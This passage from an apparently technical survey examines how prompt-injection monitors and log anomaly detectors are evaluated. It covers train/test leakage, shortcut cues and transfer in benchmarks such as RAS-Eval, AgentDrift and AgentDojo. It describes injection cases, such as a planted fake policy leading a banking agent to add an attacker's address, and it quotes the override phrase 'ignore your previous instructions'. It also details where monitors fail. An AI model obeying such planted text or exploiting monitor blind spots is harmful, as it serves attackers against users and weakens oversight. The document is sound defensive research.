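Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *ATBench* that real trajectories can be expensive, sensitive or unsafe to collect. Many datasets therefore come from simulations. In some, such as AgentDojo, a real agent works with invented data. AgentDojo simulates a bank, an office workspace, Slack and a travel booking site. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, paired AgentDojo's user tasks with its attacker tasks, worded each attack in six ways and collected about 23,000 runs from each of six models.

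In other datasets, a language model generates the whole run, including simulated tool outputs. These datasets include ATBench, with 1,000 trajectories, and *AgentDrift*, with 12,536 (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026).

| Dataset | Tasks | Trajectories | Source of the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAS-Eval | 80 | 605 benign, 3,797 attacked | Eight models for benign runs, one for attacked runs |
| AgentDojo, as Kale and Vishwanath used it | 97 user tasks | About 23,000 per model | Six models, studied separately |
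| AgentDrift | 250 | 12,536 | One model wrote everything |
| ATBench | Separate scenarios, some in a safe and an unsafe version | 1,000 | One model simulated agents and tools |

RAS-Eval has 55 runs per task on average, and AgentDrift has 50. If a researcher shuffles RAS-Eval's runs and trains on 70% of them, a typical test run shares its task with nearly 40 training runs.

### What training and test runs can share

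Tasks are only one of the things that can end up on both sides of a split.

| Shared item | Example | What a monitor may learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Many runs of "set an alarm for seven" | The tools and arguments that normally go with the task |
| World | The same invented user, company and contacts | Names that occur mostly in attacked runs |
| Tool set | The same calendar and email tools | The format of those tools' results |
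| Attack template | The same "ignore your previous instructions" | The attacker's wording or account number |
| Generating model | One model behind all the attacked runs | That model's style |

A split that separates one of these items may leave the others shared between training and test data. Some sharing is realistic, as with recurring faults in logs, because a company that monitors its own invoicing agent will see the same tools and similar tasks every day.

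### Random and task-disjoint splits on RAS-Eval

Zavrak measured the effect of shared tasks in RAS-Eval, whose 80 tasks cover calendars, alarms, files, databases and web search. In the attacked sessions, an adversary altered the arguments of tool calls, the tools' responses or both.

Zavrak turned each session into a graph with one node per tool call. Links connect consecutive calls and calls that appear to pass data to each other. For example, if `read_file` returns an address that later appears in the arguments of `send_email`, a link joins the two. A graph neural network updates each node's numbers using those of its neighbours, combines all the nodes into one description of the session, and classifies the session as benign or attacked.

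For the task-disjoint test, Zavrak assigned 70% of the tasks to training, 10% to deciding when to stop training and 20% to testing. The random split used the same proportions but ignored tasks. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over three repeats, for the two feature sets described earlier (metadata and sentence embeddings of the content).

| Features | Random split | Disjoint tasks | Difference |
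|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 | 0.258 |
| Content | 0.992 | 0.891 | 0.101 |

Metadata can reveal the task because different tasks use different tools. The hash of a call's arguments may also help reveal it. If several models correctly set an alarm for seven o'clock with identical arguments, their calls all have the same hash, and an attack that changes the time to nine produces a different one. A monitor that has seen the task in training can learn which hash is normal, but this doesn't help with a new task.

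Zavrak concludes that metadata encourages memorisation of tasks, while content captures differences that carry over to new ones. AUROC fell less with content than with metadata, but the content score also started close to the maximum. The share of wrongly ordered pairs (one minus AUROC) rose from 0.8% to 10.9% with content, a nearly 14-fold increase, and from 10.2% to 36.0% with metadata.

The exact size of the metadata gap is uncertain. A fifth of 80 tasks is only 16, and the 0.640 score has a standard deviation of 0.106. Zavrak attributes that score to one type of graph network in one table and to another type elsewhere, so the two metadata scores may not come from the same network.

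#### Simpler classifiers on the same text

Zavrak also gave simpler classifiers only the average and maximum of each dimension of the content embeddings over all the calls in a session. These classifiers had no information about the order of the calls or the links between them. All results below use disjoint tasks.

| Classifier | Uses the graph | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | No | 0.975 |
| Random forest | No | 0.974 |
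| GraphSAGE, the best graph network | Yes | 0.917 |
| Logistic regression | No | 0.917 |
| Neural network without a graph | No | 0.896 |

The two tree ensembles, XGBoost and random forest, beat every graph network, and logistic regression matched the best of them. The text of the calls was therefore enough for a high score on this dataset, without information about their sequence.

The F1 scores aren't comparable, although they are even further apart, at 0.958 for XGBoost and 0.731 for GraphSAGE. Judging by the reported recall and false-positive rates, XGBoost's score is the ordinary F1 for attacked sessions, while GraphSAGE's is a macro-F1 over both classes. About 86% of the sessions are attacked, so flagging every session would give an ordinary F1 of roughly 0.93.

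GraphSAGE's recall depended on the kind of manipulation. In one repeat, it caught 86.9% of the 527 sessions in which both arguments and responses were false, 81.8% of the 77 in which only the responses were false, and 36.8% of the 57 in which only the arguments were false. The payroll email with an altered address is an attack of the last kind, and Zavrak suggests that such a small change in the embedding can fall within normal variation.

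### One model behind every attack

In RAS-Eval, the benign sessions come from eight language models, but every attacked session comes from one of them, GLM-4-Flash. Separating the tasks doesn't remove this difference between the two classes, so a monitor could learn to recognise GLM-4-Flash instead of the attacks.

As a rough calculation, suppose GLM-4-Flash produced one-eighth of the benign sessions, and a monitor flags every session in its style. The monitor would catch all the attacks and wrongly flag 12.5% of benign sessions. Its AUROC would be (1 + 0.875)/2, or about 0.94, even though it could not recognise an attack. For comparison, GraphSAGE had an AUROC of 0.917 and a false-positive rate of 10.7%.

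Zavrak tested for this problem by training a classifier to identify GLM-4-Flash among the benign sessions, using only metadata. Its AUROC was 0.41, worse than chance, so metadata don't appear to identify the model. But the high scores came from content, which this test excluded, and Zavrak acknowledges that the embeddings may capture a model's style. Comparing attacked and benign sessions from GLM-4-Flash alone would show whether the scores reflect the attacks or the model's style, but RAS-Eval has too few benign sessions from that model. Until someone attacks several models, the content results can't be treated as a measure of attack detection alone.

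Adding benign data from elsewhere can create the same problem. Zavrak merged RAS-Eval and ATBench with 832 benign sessions from a different agent framework, and GraphSAGE's AUROC rose to 0.971. Because all the added sessions were benign, a monitor could label them correctly by recognising the framework. Zavrak treats the result as performance on a familiar mixture of sources, not as evidence that more benign data helps.

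#### Paired scenarios in ATBench

Scores were much lower on ATBench alone, where the best classifier, a random forest, had an AUROC of 0.784. Zavrak used a random split here, reasoning that the trajectories have no shared task structure. However, Li and colleagues report building safe and unsafe versions of the same scenario, and a random split can put one version in the training set and the other in the test set.

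This kind of sharing could lower a score. If the unsafe version is in the training set, a monitor that merely recognises the scenario will label the safe version unsafe too. Shared tasks inflate scores only when runs of the same task tend to have the same label, or when the monitor can learn from earlier runs what is normal for that task.

### World identity in AgentDrift

Pinjari and Saint-Germain built AgentDrift to train and test monitors that locate an indirect prompt injection, an instruction planted in content that the agent reads. Each trajectory starts with a task and a "world" consisting of an invented user, a company, a date and three or four contacts. The language model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct then writes the whole trajectory, including a label for every step, in one response. A program rejects trajectories that use tools outside the domain or whose labels don't fit the intended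 kind of trajectory.

Each of the 71,024 steps has one of four labels:

- *benign*: the step serves the user's task;
- *injection point*: the result contains a planted instruction that the agent later follows;
- *hijacked*: the agent's action serves the attacker;
- *failed injection*: the result contains a planted instruction that the agent refuses.

In one banking example, a user asks to apply for a loan and check its fees. The agent checks the credit score and the balance, both benign steps. The fee lookup that follows is the injection point, because it returns the fees along with a fake policy with instructions to send sensitive information to an outside address. The agent then adds the address as a beneficiary, which is a hijacked step.

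| Kind of trajectory | Number | Pattern of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 4,000 | Every step is benign |
| Full hijack | 3,136 | Every step after the injection is hijacked |
| Partial hijack | 1,500 | One or two hijacked steps, then the agent returns to the task |
| Delayed execution | 900 | The agent continues normally, takes one hijacked step and resumes |
| Failed attack | 1,500 | The agent refuses the planted instruction |
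| Hard negative | 1,500 | Every step is benign, but some content looks suspicious |

Pinjari and Saint-Germain checked 1,200 trajectories by hand and found 99.6% of the labels correct. They had also used the same language model to review the whole dataset, but it flagged 1,494 of the 1,500 hard negatives, mostly because harmless requests looked malicious. So they didn't use its results to filter the data.

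#### Predicting attacks from names

AgentDrift was meant to contain 250 worlds, 50 for each of five domains (email, banking, web, coding and medical). A separate job generated each of the six kinds of trajectory, and all the jobs in a domain were supposed to share one stored list of worlds. But many jobs started before the list existed and created their own. Only the email jobs all used the same list. AgentDrift therefore contains 1,141 different worlds, and in the other four domains most worlds occur in only one kind of trajectory.

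To measure the effect, Pinjari and Saint-Germain wrote a lookup that ignores everything the agent does. For each test trajectory, it finds the same world in the training set and predicts the most common category for that world. If the world is new, it predicts benign. This lookup distinguished attacked trajectories from others with 86.1% accuracy, compared with 55.8% for always answering "not attacked". All but 13 of the 1,881 test trajectories had a world that also occurred in training.

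The results by domain confirm the cause. Accuracy was between 93.3% and 98.2% in the four domains with separate lists, but only 47.7% in email, where every world occurs in every category. A monitor that reads names and addresses as ordinary text could learn the same association, so a high score on the standard split is not evidence that it detects injections.

#### A classifier based on surface features

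Pinjari and Saint-Germain also trained a logistic regression on six simple features, including the number of steps, the number of recipients outside the user's known domains, and the number of suspicious phrases such as "security notice". None of the six features uses names or the order of events.

| Kind of trajectory | Flagged in the test set | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full hijack | 410 of 466 | 88.0% |
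| Partial hijack | 19 of 231 | 8.2% |
| Delayed execution | 31 of 134 | 23.1% |
| Benign | 63 of 600 | 10.5% |
| Failed attack | 42 of 225 | 18.7% |
| Hard negative | 26 of 225 | 11.6% |

The classifier found 55.4% of all attacks, but it flagged partial hijacks less often than it flagged benign trajectories. Its F1 of 0.647 is slightly above the 0.61 from flagging every trajectory. It also flagged failed attacks more often than benign trajectories, since a planted instruction leaves suspicious text in the record even if the agent refuses it.

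Pinjari and Saint-Germain's own lookup was right in 86.1% of test cases without using any actions, compared with 73.3% for the surface classifier. This contradicts their conclusion that nobody can solve the benchmark without modelling the sequence of actions. The low recall on partial hijacks shows only that these six features are not enough to find them.

#### Anonymised and held-out worlds

The dataset's creators recommend two remedies, and ask researchers to report which one they used.

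The first approach is to replace names, companies and addresses with placeholders that preserve their relationships. For example, "aisha.khan@usbank.com" might become "contact 1 at the user's company", and the attacker's address might become "unknown person at an outside company". The monitor can still check whether a message leaves the company, but it can no longer memorise who works there.

The other is to hold out worlds, so that no world in the test set appears in training. This leaves the text unchanged and prevents the lookup from working. However, two worlds can still share a company or a name, and most tasks would still appear in both training and test sets. Tasks reveal less about the label than worlds do, because all but two of the 250 tasks occur in every category, but a test on new tasks would need a further split.

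Neither remedy removes repeated attack text. Of the 7,036 planted instructions, 28.9% name an address at the same invented domain, "ext-audit.com". Pinjari and Saint-Germain recommend masking such addresses at test time. Their surface classifier uses no identities, so its results can't show how much worse a text-reading monitor would perform under either remedy.

### Attack wording and attacker accounts

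Some benchmarks prevent near-copies of an attack from appearing on both sides of the train/test split. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) keeps all paraphrases and disguised versions of a source example on the same side. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) does the same with pairs of nearly identical injections. Both approaches correspond to group-disjoint splits of log data.

Separating the attack text may still not be enough. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen prompt-injection detectors, small classifiers that screen each tool result before the agent reads it. Liu set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of harmless inputs. At that setting, PIGuard caught 95.1% of injections on the BIPIA benchmark but only 2.1% on AgentDojo.

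PIGuard's training data contain 1,116 BIPIA inputs, which explains much of the difference. BIPIA splits its attacks into training and test halves, and Liu found no test attacks in PIGuard's training data. But PIGuard's recall fell only from 97.9% to 95.1% when it was tested on unseen attacks alone. The attacks in both halves come from the same source, and BIPIA inserts them into the same kinds of emails, tables and code answers. Testing on unseen attacks therefore gave almost no indication that PIGuard would fail on AgentDojo.

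Liu also placed attacks from another benchmark, InjecAgent, in the product names of a simulated shop. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 attacks as short prompts, but not inside tool results. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the injections that used those 53 attacks and 55.8% of those that used the other nine. Nine attacks are too few to make this small difference meaningful, but training on the wording gave no visible advantage. Liu concludes that detectors work best when the whole input resembles their training inputs.

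A detector can also recognize an attack by its account number. AgentDojo uses the same attacker account throughout an application, so all the banking attacks use one bank account. Kale and Vishwanath trained on half the user tasks and half the attacker tasks so they could test on combinations in which both were new, but the attacker's account could still have appeared in training. They also removed test attacks if the training data contained the same point in the same task without the injection.

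The monitors are linear probes, simple classifiers applied to the agent model's internal activity. The best version ranked attacks above the matching harmless moments with a median AUROC of 0.98 in familiar applications and 0.92 in new ones, where none of the accounts had appeared in training. New tools and tasks may explain part of the drop, so it doesn't measure the effect of new accounts alone.

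### Benchmark text in a judge's training data

Using a language model as a judge can introduce another kind of leakage, because the vast amount of text it was trained on may include the benchmark's trajectories, their labels or a paper explaining the attacks. Even a perfect split of the benchmark can't prevent this. The same problem now arises when language models are applied to public logs such as HDFS and BGL. DeepLog, by contrast, learned only from the log it monitored, so its developers could inspect all its training data.

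In *LessLeak-Bench*, Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025) measured such overlap for StarCoder, a family of programming models whose training data are public. They compared those data with 83 software benchmarks, using a program to find similar texts and having people check 6,643 possible matches. They counted exact copies and items with the same meaning but different wording.

The average overlap was small, at 4.8% for Python benchmarks, 2.8% for Java and 0.7% for C and C++, but it varied widely between benchmarks. The training data contained all of QuixBugs and 10.6% of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of software repair. On the programming benchmark APPS, one StarCoder model solved leaked problems at 4.9 times the rate of non-leaked ones. Memorization may not explain the whole difference, because the leaked problems may also have been easier.

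These figures are for programming. Similar measurements are difficult for safety judges because many developers don't disclose their training data. Liu used dates instead. Llama-3.1-8B's training data end in December 2023, six months before AgentDojo was released, so this judge can't have memorised it. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 55.3% of AgentDojo injections, while the newer Qwen2.5-7B caught 57.4%. The scores are similar, so there is no sign that Qwen benefited from training on the benchmark, but two models are too few to rule it out.

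Dates are less useful for current judges, because AgentDojo and the trajectory benchmark R-Judge have been public since 2024 and a judge with training data from 2026 may have been trained on both. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing new test cases and keeping them private, but the new cases must differ from the published ones in more than wording. A judge trained on many AgentDojo attacks may recognise a paraphrase as easily as the original.

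A judge can also be based on the model that generated the benchmark's trajectories. Qwen3-235B generated the trajectories in ATBench, and Li and colleagues tested a version of it as a judge. The judge's F1 was 0.61, below the 0.66 from flagging every trajectory, so using a related model brought no obvious benefit there.

### Tests on new tools, benchmarks and agents

Testing a monitor outside its benchmark is the most direct way to find out whether it has learned more than patterns specific to that benchmark. Few such tests exist, and most involve new tools or datasets rather than newer agents or later periods.

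Kale and Vishwanath trained probes on two AgentDojo applications and tested them on the other two. They set the threshold to flag 1% of normal tool results in the training applications. The probes flagged 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent in the training applications and 82% in new ones (medians over six models). A simpler classifier that reads only the latest tool result flagged 38% in new applications, but 87% when the threshold was based on normal results from the new application. Much of its low detection rate therefore came from the threshold rather than from how it ranked attacks.

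Liu's comparison also used the airline and retail tools in τ-bench. The fifteen detectors' rankings by recall on AgentDojo and τ-bench were only weakly related, though their rankings by false-positive rate were much more stable. Prismor's recall fell from 72.2% on AgentDojo to 15.2% on τ-bench, while Sheltron's rose from 20.1% to 95.2%. Two detectors had high recall on both benchmarks, Horizon-Labs (82.2% and 100%) and Wolf Defender (73.8% and 90.8%). Horizon-Labs was trained on structured tool results with planted instructions, and Liu found no text from AgentDojo or InjecAgent in the parts of its training data that contain such injections.

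Judges of whole trajectories also transfer well between some benchmarks and poorly between others. In *TRACE*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned judges on one benchmark and tested them on others with different tools. An ordinary judge trained on Pre-Ex-Bench, a synthetic collection of planned actions, gave nearly every case the same verdict when tested on the agent records in ASSEBench. Yet a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B was 90.5% accurate on a held-out part of Pre-Ex-Bench. Their own system, which summarises the trajectory before judging it, transferred better to ASSEBench. Both kinds of judge did well when trained on ASSEBench and tested on R-Judge, which Hong and colleagues attribute to the similarity of the two datasets.

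A monitor can score lower on a second benchmark because that benchmark is harder, not because the monitor overfitted to the first. AgentDoG, a judge trained on trajectories, had an accuracy of 91.8% on R-Judge but 64.0% on ATBench. GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model, fell almost as much, from 90.8% to 69.0%, so most of AgentDoG's drop is probably due to ATBench being harder. Li and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a small model on 2,000 new trajectories from ATBench's generator raised the model's accuracy on R-Judge from 81.0% to 87.6%.

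*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) tests a defence that changes the agent's actions. The defence was configured on 55 file-system tasks and then tested on eight other kinds of tools, including databases and shopping sites. Attacks succeeded in 41.0% to 63.4% of cases against unprotected agents, depending on the model, and in 0% to 6.8% with the defence. This is encouraging evidence that the defence transfers to new tools, but attack success rates don't measure how often a monitor would raise false alarms.

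None of these studies trains a monitor on one agent model's runs and tests it on a newer model. Kale and Vishwanath used six models, but trained and tested a separate probe for each. A newer model may plan differently, call tools in another order or phrase tool arguments differently, and any of these changes could raise the monitor's false-positive rate. The BGL log covers months of a supercomputer's operation, but none of these studies covers an agent for that long.

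Part of this test is already possible with RAS-Eval. A researcher could train a detector on the benign sessions of seven models and measure its false alarms on the eighth. Measuring recall the same way would require attacks on more than one model.

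## Simple baselines and surface cues

A strict split keeps a detector from benefiting from memorised data, but it doesn't show what the detector has to recognise to score well. Researchers can find out by testing a deliberately weak method. Suppose a method that only counts events, and so ignores their order, gets an F1 of 0.96. If a neural network that reads the events in order also scores 0.96 on that benchmark, its score is no evidence that it learned anything from the order.

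The network may still have learned something about order that the benchmark can't measure. If a weak method fails on a benchmark, as AgentDrift's surface classifier does on partial hijacks, that doesn't prove the benchmark is hard.

### Counting the events in an HDFS session

DeepLog and many later detectors look for faults that change the order of events. *A Critical Review of Common Log Data Sets* (Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger, 2024) examined six public datasets and found that most of their anomalies do not change the order of events, and that simple techniques are enough for high detection rates. Scripts for several such techniques are in ait-aecid's public code repository, *anomaly-detection-log-datasets*.

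The best simple baseline on HDFS stores the count vectors of normal training sessions. It compares each new session's vector with the most similar stored one and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold. The distance is based on the sum of the absolute differences between the counts.

For example, the most common normal sequence in HDFS has 22 events and begins 5, 5, 5, 22, 11, where each number stands for an event type. Suppose the detector has stored this session and then receives two others. Session A contains the same events but begins 5, 22, 5, 5, 11. Session B contains only 5, 22.

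| Event type | 5 | 9 | 11 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 26 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored session | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Session A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Session B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Session A has a distance of zero, so the detector correctly passes it, as A is the second most common normal sequence. Session B differs by 2 in event 5 and by 3 in each of six other events, for a total of 20. One simple way to scale this to between 0 and 1 is to divide by the 24 events in the two sessions, which gives 0.83. This is above the script's threshold of 0.06, so the detector flags B.

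Session B is also a real example, and 1,643 anomalous sessions in HDFS look exactly like it. They start like normal sessions and then stop, so most of the usual events are missing. A detector can detect this without using the order of events.

ait-aecid trained each method on a random 1% of the normal sessions, about 5,600, and tested it on all the others.

| Feature compared with training data | Uses order | Precision | Recall | F1 |
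|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event types | No | 0.985 | 0.360 | 0.527 |
| Number of events | No | 0.991 | 0.370 | 0.539 |
| Count vector | No | 0.924 | 0.990 | 0.956 |
| Pairs of consecutive events | Yes | 0.912 | 0.804 | 0.854 |
| Runs of three consecutive events | Yes | 0.828 | 0.933 | 0.877 |
| Edits needed to match a known sequence | Yes | 0.947 | 0.576 | 0.716 |

Count vectors beat all three methods that use event order, with an F1 of 0.956. Du and colleagues reported about the same F1, 0.96, for DeepLog, which they trained on a similar number of sessions.

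According to the repository's statistics, only 316 of the 16,838 anomalous sessions share their count vector with a normal session, and 17 of these also share their full sequence with one. Event order is therefore essential for separating at most 299 anomalous sessions (1.8%) from normal ones.

Using the order of events can also make the task harder. The normal sessions contain 21,690 different sequences but only 257 different count vectors. The three most common sequences differ only in the position of event 22 among the first four events. A detector that uses order has to learn from a small sample that such differences are harmless, while a count vector removes them.

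Even this simple method needs a suitable threshold. The scripts use 0.06 for count vectors and 0.02 for pairs of events. An operator without labelled anomalies could not directly check which value works best.

### Flagging unseen events in BGL

An even simpler rule stores the event types that occur in normal training data and flags events of any other type. It found only 36% of the anomalous sessions in HDFS. But on BGL, where ait-aecid applied it to single messages, it caught 348,532 of 348,698 anomalous messages and wrongly flagged 4,912 of about 4.36 million normal ones, for an F1 of 0.993.

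This probably has much to do with how BGL was labelled. Experts tagged alerts partly with rules that match message text, so a message's type often determines its label, and a list of normal types nearly reproduces the experts' rules. In HDFS, by contrast, many faulty sessions contain only ordinary messages.

The BGL test also overstated how useful the rule would be in practice. The script drew its 43,992 training messages at random from all the normal messages in the seven-month log, so the sample included periods that an operator would not yet have seen.

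A short calculation shows how much this helps. Suppose a harmless message type occurs *n* times. The rule raises false alarms for it only if none of its messages is in the 1% sample, which has a probability of about 0.99^*n*. In that case it flags all *n* of them, so the expected number of false alarms is

*n* × 0.99^*n*

This peaks at 37 when *n* is about 100. Rarer types cause few alarms because they have few messages, and more common types cause few because they are almost certain to be in the sample. A chronological split has no such limit, because the rule flags every copy of a harmless message type that first appears after the training period.

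DeepLog's many false alarms on the later part of BGL had the same cause. The F1 of 0.993 therefore shows that BGL is an easy benchmark when the training data come from the whole period, but not that an operator could rely on the rule.

### Principal component analysis with word vectors

A simple method can also do well on a chronological split if it can handle new messages. *Try with Simpler* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with principal component analysis (PCA), which log researchers have used since before DeepLog.

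PCA finds the directions in which the training data vary most. Suppose a normal program closes every file it opens. Its sessions have equal numbers of "open" and "close" events, such as (3, 3) or (8, 8), so they all lie on a diagonal line. A session with 5 "open" and 2 "close" events lies off the line. The nearest point on the line is (3.5, 3.5), which leaves a difference of (1.5, −1.5). The anomaly score is the squared length of this difference, 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5. A session at (20, 20) scores zero, although it is far longer than any session in training.

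For real logs, a matrix *P* contains the *k* main directions. If *v* is the vector of a session, the score is

‖(*I* − *PP*ᵀ)*v*‖²

where *PP*ᵀ*v* is the part of the session that fits those directions. The detector flags the session if the score is above a threshold.

PCA on count vectors ignores new event types because they have no position in the vector. Yang and colleagues measured this effect on the Spirit dataset by choosing three training sets of the same size. PCA's F1 was 0.738 when 404 event types in the test data were missing from training, 0.872 when 311 were missing, and 0.935 when 283 were missing.

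Their improved version, SemPCA, replaces the counts with semantic vectors, built from word vectors that a model learned from outside text. This lets it handle new messages, but it still ignores order because it adds up the vectors of all the events in a session.

Yang and colleagues compared the methods on three public logs and two industrial ones, NC from a university network centre and MC from a car manufacturer. They trained on the earliest 60% of sequences, tuned settings on the next 10% and tested on the last 30%. The table gives F1 scores, with the floor calculated from the share of anomalies in each test set.

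| Detector | HDFS | BGL | Spirit | MC | NC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.897 | 0.722 | 0.934 | 0.954 | 0.887 |
| SemPCA | 0.981 | 0.946 | 0.950 | 0.965 | 0.953 |
| PLELog | 0.973 | 0.988 | 0.971 | 0.984 | 0.999 |
| LogRobust | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.940 | 0.985 | 0.995 |
| Flagging everything | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.46 | Not disclosed | 0.04 |

SemPCA's average is 0.959, compared with 0.879 for ordinary PCA and 0.983 for LogRobust, the supervised neural network. SemPCA took 0.28 seconds to train on average, while LogRobust took 27 minutes. DeepLog, also a neural network, had a precision of 0.162 on BGL, lower than the 17.75% share of anomalies in the test set, so flagging everything would have given a higher F1.

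The complex models did clearly better on some datasets, which the averages don't show. On BGL, SemPCA caught every anomaly, but with a precision of 0.897 it raised about 520 false alarms, compared with about five for LogRobust. On the university's logs, SemPCA missed about 15 of 169 anomalous windows, while LogRobust missed about one. An operator might well accept half an hour of training for such an improvement.

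But LogRobust needs enough labelled data to achieve this. Yang and colleagues repeated the test with random samples of the training set. The next table gives the average F1 over ten samples of each size.

| Detector and share of training data | HDFS | BGL | Spirit | MC | NC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemPCA, 1% | 0.980 | 0.908 | 0.916 | 0.964 | 0.948 |
| LogRobust, 1% | 0.924 | 0.718 | 0.227 | 0.788 | 0.979 |
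| SemPCA, 20% | 0.981 | 0.945 | 0.924 | 0.964 | 0.980 |
| LogRobust, 20% | 0.997 | 0.972 | 0.606 | 0.911 | 0.998 |

SemPCA did better than LogRobust on every log except the university's with 1% of the data, but LogRobust did better on three of the five with 20%. LogRobust's results on Spirit varied greatly between samples, with a standard deviation of about 0.3.

Yang and colleagues describe SemPCA as unsupervised, and its training uses no labels. But they chose the settings of every method, including SemPCA's threshold, to maximise F1 on labelled validation data, which an operator may not have.

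### Are labels more important than complexity?

SemPCA's results suggest that much of the advantage of recent detectors comes from the word vectors, not the neural network. Ali and colleagues found further evidence for this when they compared eight methods on seven datasets and gave the classical methods word vectors too. Among the supervised methods, random forests and support vector machines were about as accurate as neural networks such as LogRobust on most datasets. The classical methods were also less sensitive to their settings.

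The gap was much larger between supervised methods and those trained only on normal data, which were significantly less accurate whether classical or deep. Ali and colleagues therefore consider random forests a good practical choice but do not yet see a good alternative to collecting labelled anomalies. Yang and colleagues found a smaller gap between SemPCA and supervised methods, but Ali and colleagues did not test SemPCA.

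Researchers have often omitted the comparison needed to show this. Of 42 studies that Ali and colleagues reviewed, fewer than half compared a deep method with a classical one trained in the same way.

*Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs* is the most extensive test of fast methods, covering 672 combinations of dataset, model, representation and preprocessing. One of its four models, which is close to the rule for unseen events, counts the words, three-letter fragments or event types in a record that did not appear in the training data. The others are a score for rare terms and the standard methods KMeans clustering and Isolation Forest, the latter of which measures how easily random divisions of the data isolate a record.

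No model was best on every dataset. With clean training data, counting unseen terms worked very well on Spirit, Thunderbird and Liberty, a supercomputer log from the same collection. On Liberty, its AUROC was close to 1 in some settings. But the method did poorly on HDFS and on LO2Token, a collection of logs from a web application service. The messages typical of failed LO2Token runs are not new, because they also appear in normal runs, though less often.

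The method also depends on clean training data. If the training set contains anomalies, their words become part of the known vocabulary, and the method's AUROC falls to about 0.5. Other models also had trouble with unfiltered data, particularly on Spirit. Most lines in that log are labelled as alerts, so a model that scores rare lines as abnormal ranks normal lines as more anomalous than alerts.

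Shuffling the data barely changed the mean F1 of these unsupervised models, from 0.60 to 0.61, but it raised a supervised decision tree's from 0.79 to 0.96. The study suggests that the unsupervised models gained little because they trained on only 5% of most logs. On Liberty, however, the unsupervised models scored unusually low when they had clean, chronological training data and only the message text, and either shuffling or including the rest of each log line improved their scores.

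The study did not test any deep models, and its F1 scores use thresholds chosen using labels. It also cites earlier work in which AutoLog, an autoencoder, clearly outperformed the simpler Isolation Forest, with F1 scores of 0.95 versus 0.70 on BGL and 0.97 versus 0.61 on HDFS.

### Three questions about a cue in an agent benchmark

Agent benchmarks can be easy in similar ways. For example, Zavrak found that tree ensembles that were not given call order beat graph networks. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, looked for other examples in benchmarks for guards, which are monitors that decide whether to block a tool call before it runs. They separate three questions that are easy to confuse.

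| Question | Test | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does a cue predict the labels? | Score a rule that uses only the cue | Whether any guard uses the cue |
| Do a guard's decisions follow the cue? | Compare how often it blocks similar steps with and without the cue | Whether something else that differs between the steps explains the result |
| Does editing the cue change the decisions? | Give the guard the same step before and after the edit | Whether the edit also changed something relevant to safety |

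Most of the tests use two datasets of single steps. AgentDojo-Traj has 1,220 steps, 352 of them unsafe, from AgentDojo's four applications. AgentHarm-Traj has 731 steps, 525 of them unsafe, from runs in which users made harmful or harmless requests. In LinuxArena, a third collection, simple text and length features also predicted which runs were attacks.

#### Tool names in AgentDojo

For AgentDojo-Traj, Demirkiran and Ernstberger built a lookup that stores each tool's most common label in the training data. For tools absent from the training data, it returns the most common label overall, "safe". The lookup does not use the user's request, the arguments or the agent's earlier actions.

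The first split kept all steps from a run in the same set, but both the training and test sets included all four applications. The lookup's F1 was 0.901, which is possible because 40 of the 51 tools always have the same label. Holding out one application at a time lowered F1 to 0.495, only slightly above the 0.45 from flagging every step.

The main reason is that only 211 of the 1,220 steps use a tool that also occurs in another application. The lookup labeled all of the other 1,009 steps "safe" and so missed the 209 unsafe ones among them. The rule for unseen events on BGL also depends on training data that cover the test vocabulary, but it fails in the opposite way, by flagging everything new.

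The lookup did poorly even on tools it had seen. It flagged 201 of those 211 steps, and its F1 of 0.797 was slightly below the 0.81 from flagging them all. Knowing that a tool was mostly unsafe in one application therefore did little to predict whether its use in another was unsafe.

A second cue is the pair of "INFORMATION" tags that AgentDojo's attack templates put around the planted text. Every unsafe step has these tags somewhere in its history, but so do 321 of the 868 safe steps. A rule that flags a step if its history contains the tags and its tool name starts with one of eleven verbs, such as "send" or "delete", catches 97.2% of unsafe steps and has an F1 of 0.802.

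#### Counting steps or interactions in AgentHarm

On AgentHarm-Traj, 72% of steps are unsafe, so flagging every step gives an F1 of 0.836 but a balanced accuracy (the average of recall and specificity) of only 0.5.

The share of unsafe steps is high partly because each step is counted separately. The 72 harmful interactions average 7.3 recorded steps each, while the 125 harmless ones average 1.6. If every interaction is weighted equally, the unsafe share falls to 37%.

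This change has a large effect on the score of TS-Guard, a language model trained to judge tool calls.

| | Every step counts equally | Every interaction counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe share | 72% | 37% |
| F1 of TS-Guard | 0.902 | 0.719 |
| F1 of flagging everything | 0.836 | 0.54 |
| Balanced accuracy of TS-Guard | 0.754 | 0.776 |

TS-Guard's F1 drops by 0.18 when interactions count equally instead of steps, although its balanced accuracy rises slightly. Calculated from the accuracy figures that Demirkiran and Ernstberger report, its recall is 0.97 with either weighting, and its specificity is 0.54 when steps count equally and 0.58 when interactions do. The guard therefore behaves almost the same under both weightings, and F1 falls because harmless cases have more weight when interactions count equally.

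TS-Guard wrongly flags more than 40% of harmless cases, which neither F1 score makes obvious. The lower score is also more impressive in one respect, since its margin over flagging everything is 0.18, compared with only 0.07 for the higher score. The appropriate weighting depends on the use. A company should count steps if it wants to know how many tool calls a guard will interrupt, and interactions if it wants to know how many users' tasks the guard will disturb.

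#### Predictive cues that are relevant to safety

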